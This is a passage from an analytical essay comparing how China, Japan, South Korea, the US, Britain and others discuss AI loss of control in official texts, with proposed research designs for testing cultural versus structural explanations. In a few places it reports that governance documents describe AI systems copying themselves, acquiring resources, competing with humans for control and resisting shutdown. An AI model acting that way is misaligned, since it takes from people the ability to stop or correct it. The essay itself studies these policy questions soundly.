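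The wider public debate moved in the same direction. In October Lee Jae-min (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University, wrote that treating AI as a tool works only while it obeys the limits people set, and that the July incidents suggested those limits were becoming hard to enforce. Lee wrote that asking for AI that reasons independently but never makes its own decisions is like ordering "a hot iced Americano". Lee saw emergency channels, such as the planned hotline between Washington and Beijing, as the least that countries could agree on.

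Imitation may also explain the change in language. By November, ministers had heard Amodei's warning and seen other leaders sign a joint text, so some may have been repeating phrases that had become normal at international meetings. But South Korean officials went to the same kinds of meeting, read the same reports and still rejected a slowdown, as the catching-up explanation predicts.

### China and the West

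China is the strongest evidence that East Asia is not generally indifferent to humans losing control of AI. In September 2021 a Chinese government committee issued ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control and that people be able to stop a system at any time. In September 2024 a state standards committee published an AI safety governance framework, which warned that a future system might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The framework's second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

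Japanese and Korean officials said nothing so explicit in their national strategies at the time. China shares much of the Confucian and Buddhist heritage that commentators use to explain the calm in Japan and Korea. It is also behind the United States and was promoting AI throughout its economy, so a country can try to catch up and still write about loss of control. China wrote about it in Chinese, although some of its leading scientists belong to the international network.

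These texts don't prove that Chinese officials are more afraid of AI than Japanese officials are. The Chinese state has long been concerned with "control", and most of its binding AI rules cover content, data and service providers. China also has developers close to the frontier whom its officials can address. This makes it a better fit than Singapore for the explanation that countries differ because some lack such developers.

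The United States fits this explanation poorly. It has most of the leading laboratories, yet on 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had set requirements for very large models. When Lutnick renamed the American AI safety institute that June, he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. A year later his department cited national security to deny foreigners access to two models. Neither American culture nor the location of the laboratories had changed between these decisions, so elections and rivalry with China explain them better.

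Britain removed "safety" from its AI institute's name in February 2025 without a change of government. The technology secretary said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. Britain therefore gave up mainly the responsible-AI part of the institute's work. This shifted the institute's focus towards catastrophic risk, but a count of how often governments say "safety" would record it as less concern about catastrophe.

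Western countries voiced much the same concerns about reliance as Asian ones. After the June ban, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against depending on a handful of AI tools, and the head of the Korean start-up Upstage called AI a strategic national asset (Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*). European governments were discussing the same dependence at the G7 summit that week (Japan Herald's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders*). Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* compares the ban to the technology controls that other countries imposed on India after its nuclear test of 1974. That memory may have sharpened the tone of Indian reactions, but Canadians reached a similar conclusion without it.

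### How culture could still matter

Culture might affect what officials say in public even if it has little influence on what they believe. Where people trust the state, ministers face fewer demands to explain how they would handle a disaster, so they can prepare quietly or not prepare at all. The polls fit this explanation only loosely, because India and Japan both relied mainly on voluntary measures even though Indians trusted their own country on AI far more than the Japanese trusted theirs.

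A dislike of public alarm is a more plausible explanation, and Japan's nuclear industry offers an example. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, operators and officials hesitated to prepare for a severe accident, partly because preparing would have suggested that the plants were not safe. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired parliament's inquiry, called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. But his commission also found that the regulators had come to serve the company they regulated. Their agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2012 the government moved regulation to a new, more independent authority, a structural change that did not require changing the culture first.

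Culture and structure worked together in that case, since deference does most damage when the person deferred to has a conflict of interest. If something similar holds for AI, we would expect technical documents to be franker than speeches. India's 2025 guidelines fit this pattern, because they discussed loss of control in the body but not in the opening overview. Singapore fits too, since the scientists' texts describe systems that resist shutdown while ministers caution against doomsday narratives. However, officials everywhere try not to frighten investors or voters, so calling this an Asian trait would require evidence that the gap between documents and speeches is wider in Asia.

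### What four cases cannot prove

There are more explanations here than countries. Suppose each of the six in the table simply sorts the four countries into "concerned" and "unconcerned". There are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 ways to do that, so a worthless explanation has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the facts by luck. If all six were worthless and independent, the chance that at least one would match is

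1 − (15/16)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 32%.

The figure rises to about 55% if the analyst can also decide afterwards whether a factor should make a country more or less concerned. These figures are only an illustration, because the real explanations overlap and are not random guesses. But they are a reason to distrust any explanation that fits neatly, including the one that links South Korea's refusal to slow down to its ambition.

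A better study would cover perhaps 40 countries and follow their official texts month by month from 2023. The people classifying each passage should not know which country it comes from. For each country, researchers would record whether it has a frontier developer, how much it depends on American models, which ministry wrote the text, how many of its officials had met the scientists who work on loss of control, and how far people trust the state. They could then use the events of 2026 to test which factor matters most. If it is dependence on American models, the texts of dependent countries should have changed most after 12 June. If it is contact with these scientists, the countries whose officials already knew them should have been the first to mention loss of control after July.

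Comparing researchers who move abroad with those who stay is another way to separate cultural from structural causes. A Japanese engineer at a laboratory in California and a former classmate in Osaka had a similar upbringing but now have different employers, colleagues and information. If the engineer's views are closer to those of American colleagues than to the classmate's, workplace and network probably matter more than culture. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to move to California, so a survey would need to record engineers' views before they leave and again a few years later.

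An experiment with officials could directly test the effect of the wish to catch up. All of them would read the same briefing on the July break-ins, and a randomly chosen half would also read an estimate of what a slowdown would cost their country. If those who read the estimate rated loss of control as less likely, as well as finding a slowdown less attractive, economic interest would be changing what officials believe as well as what they are willing to do.
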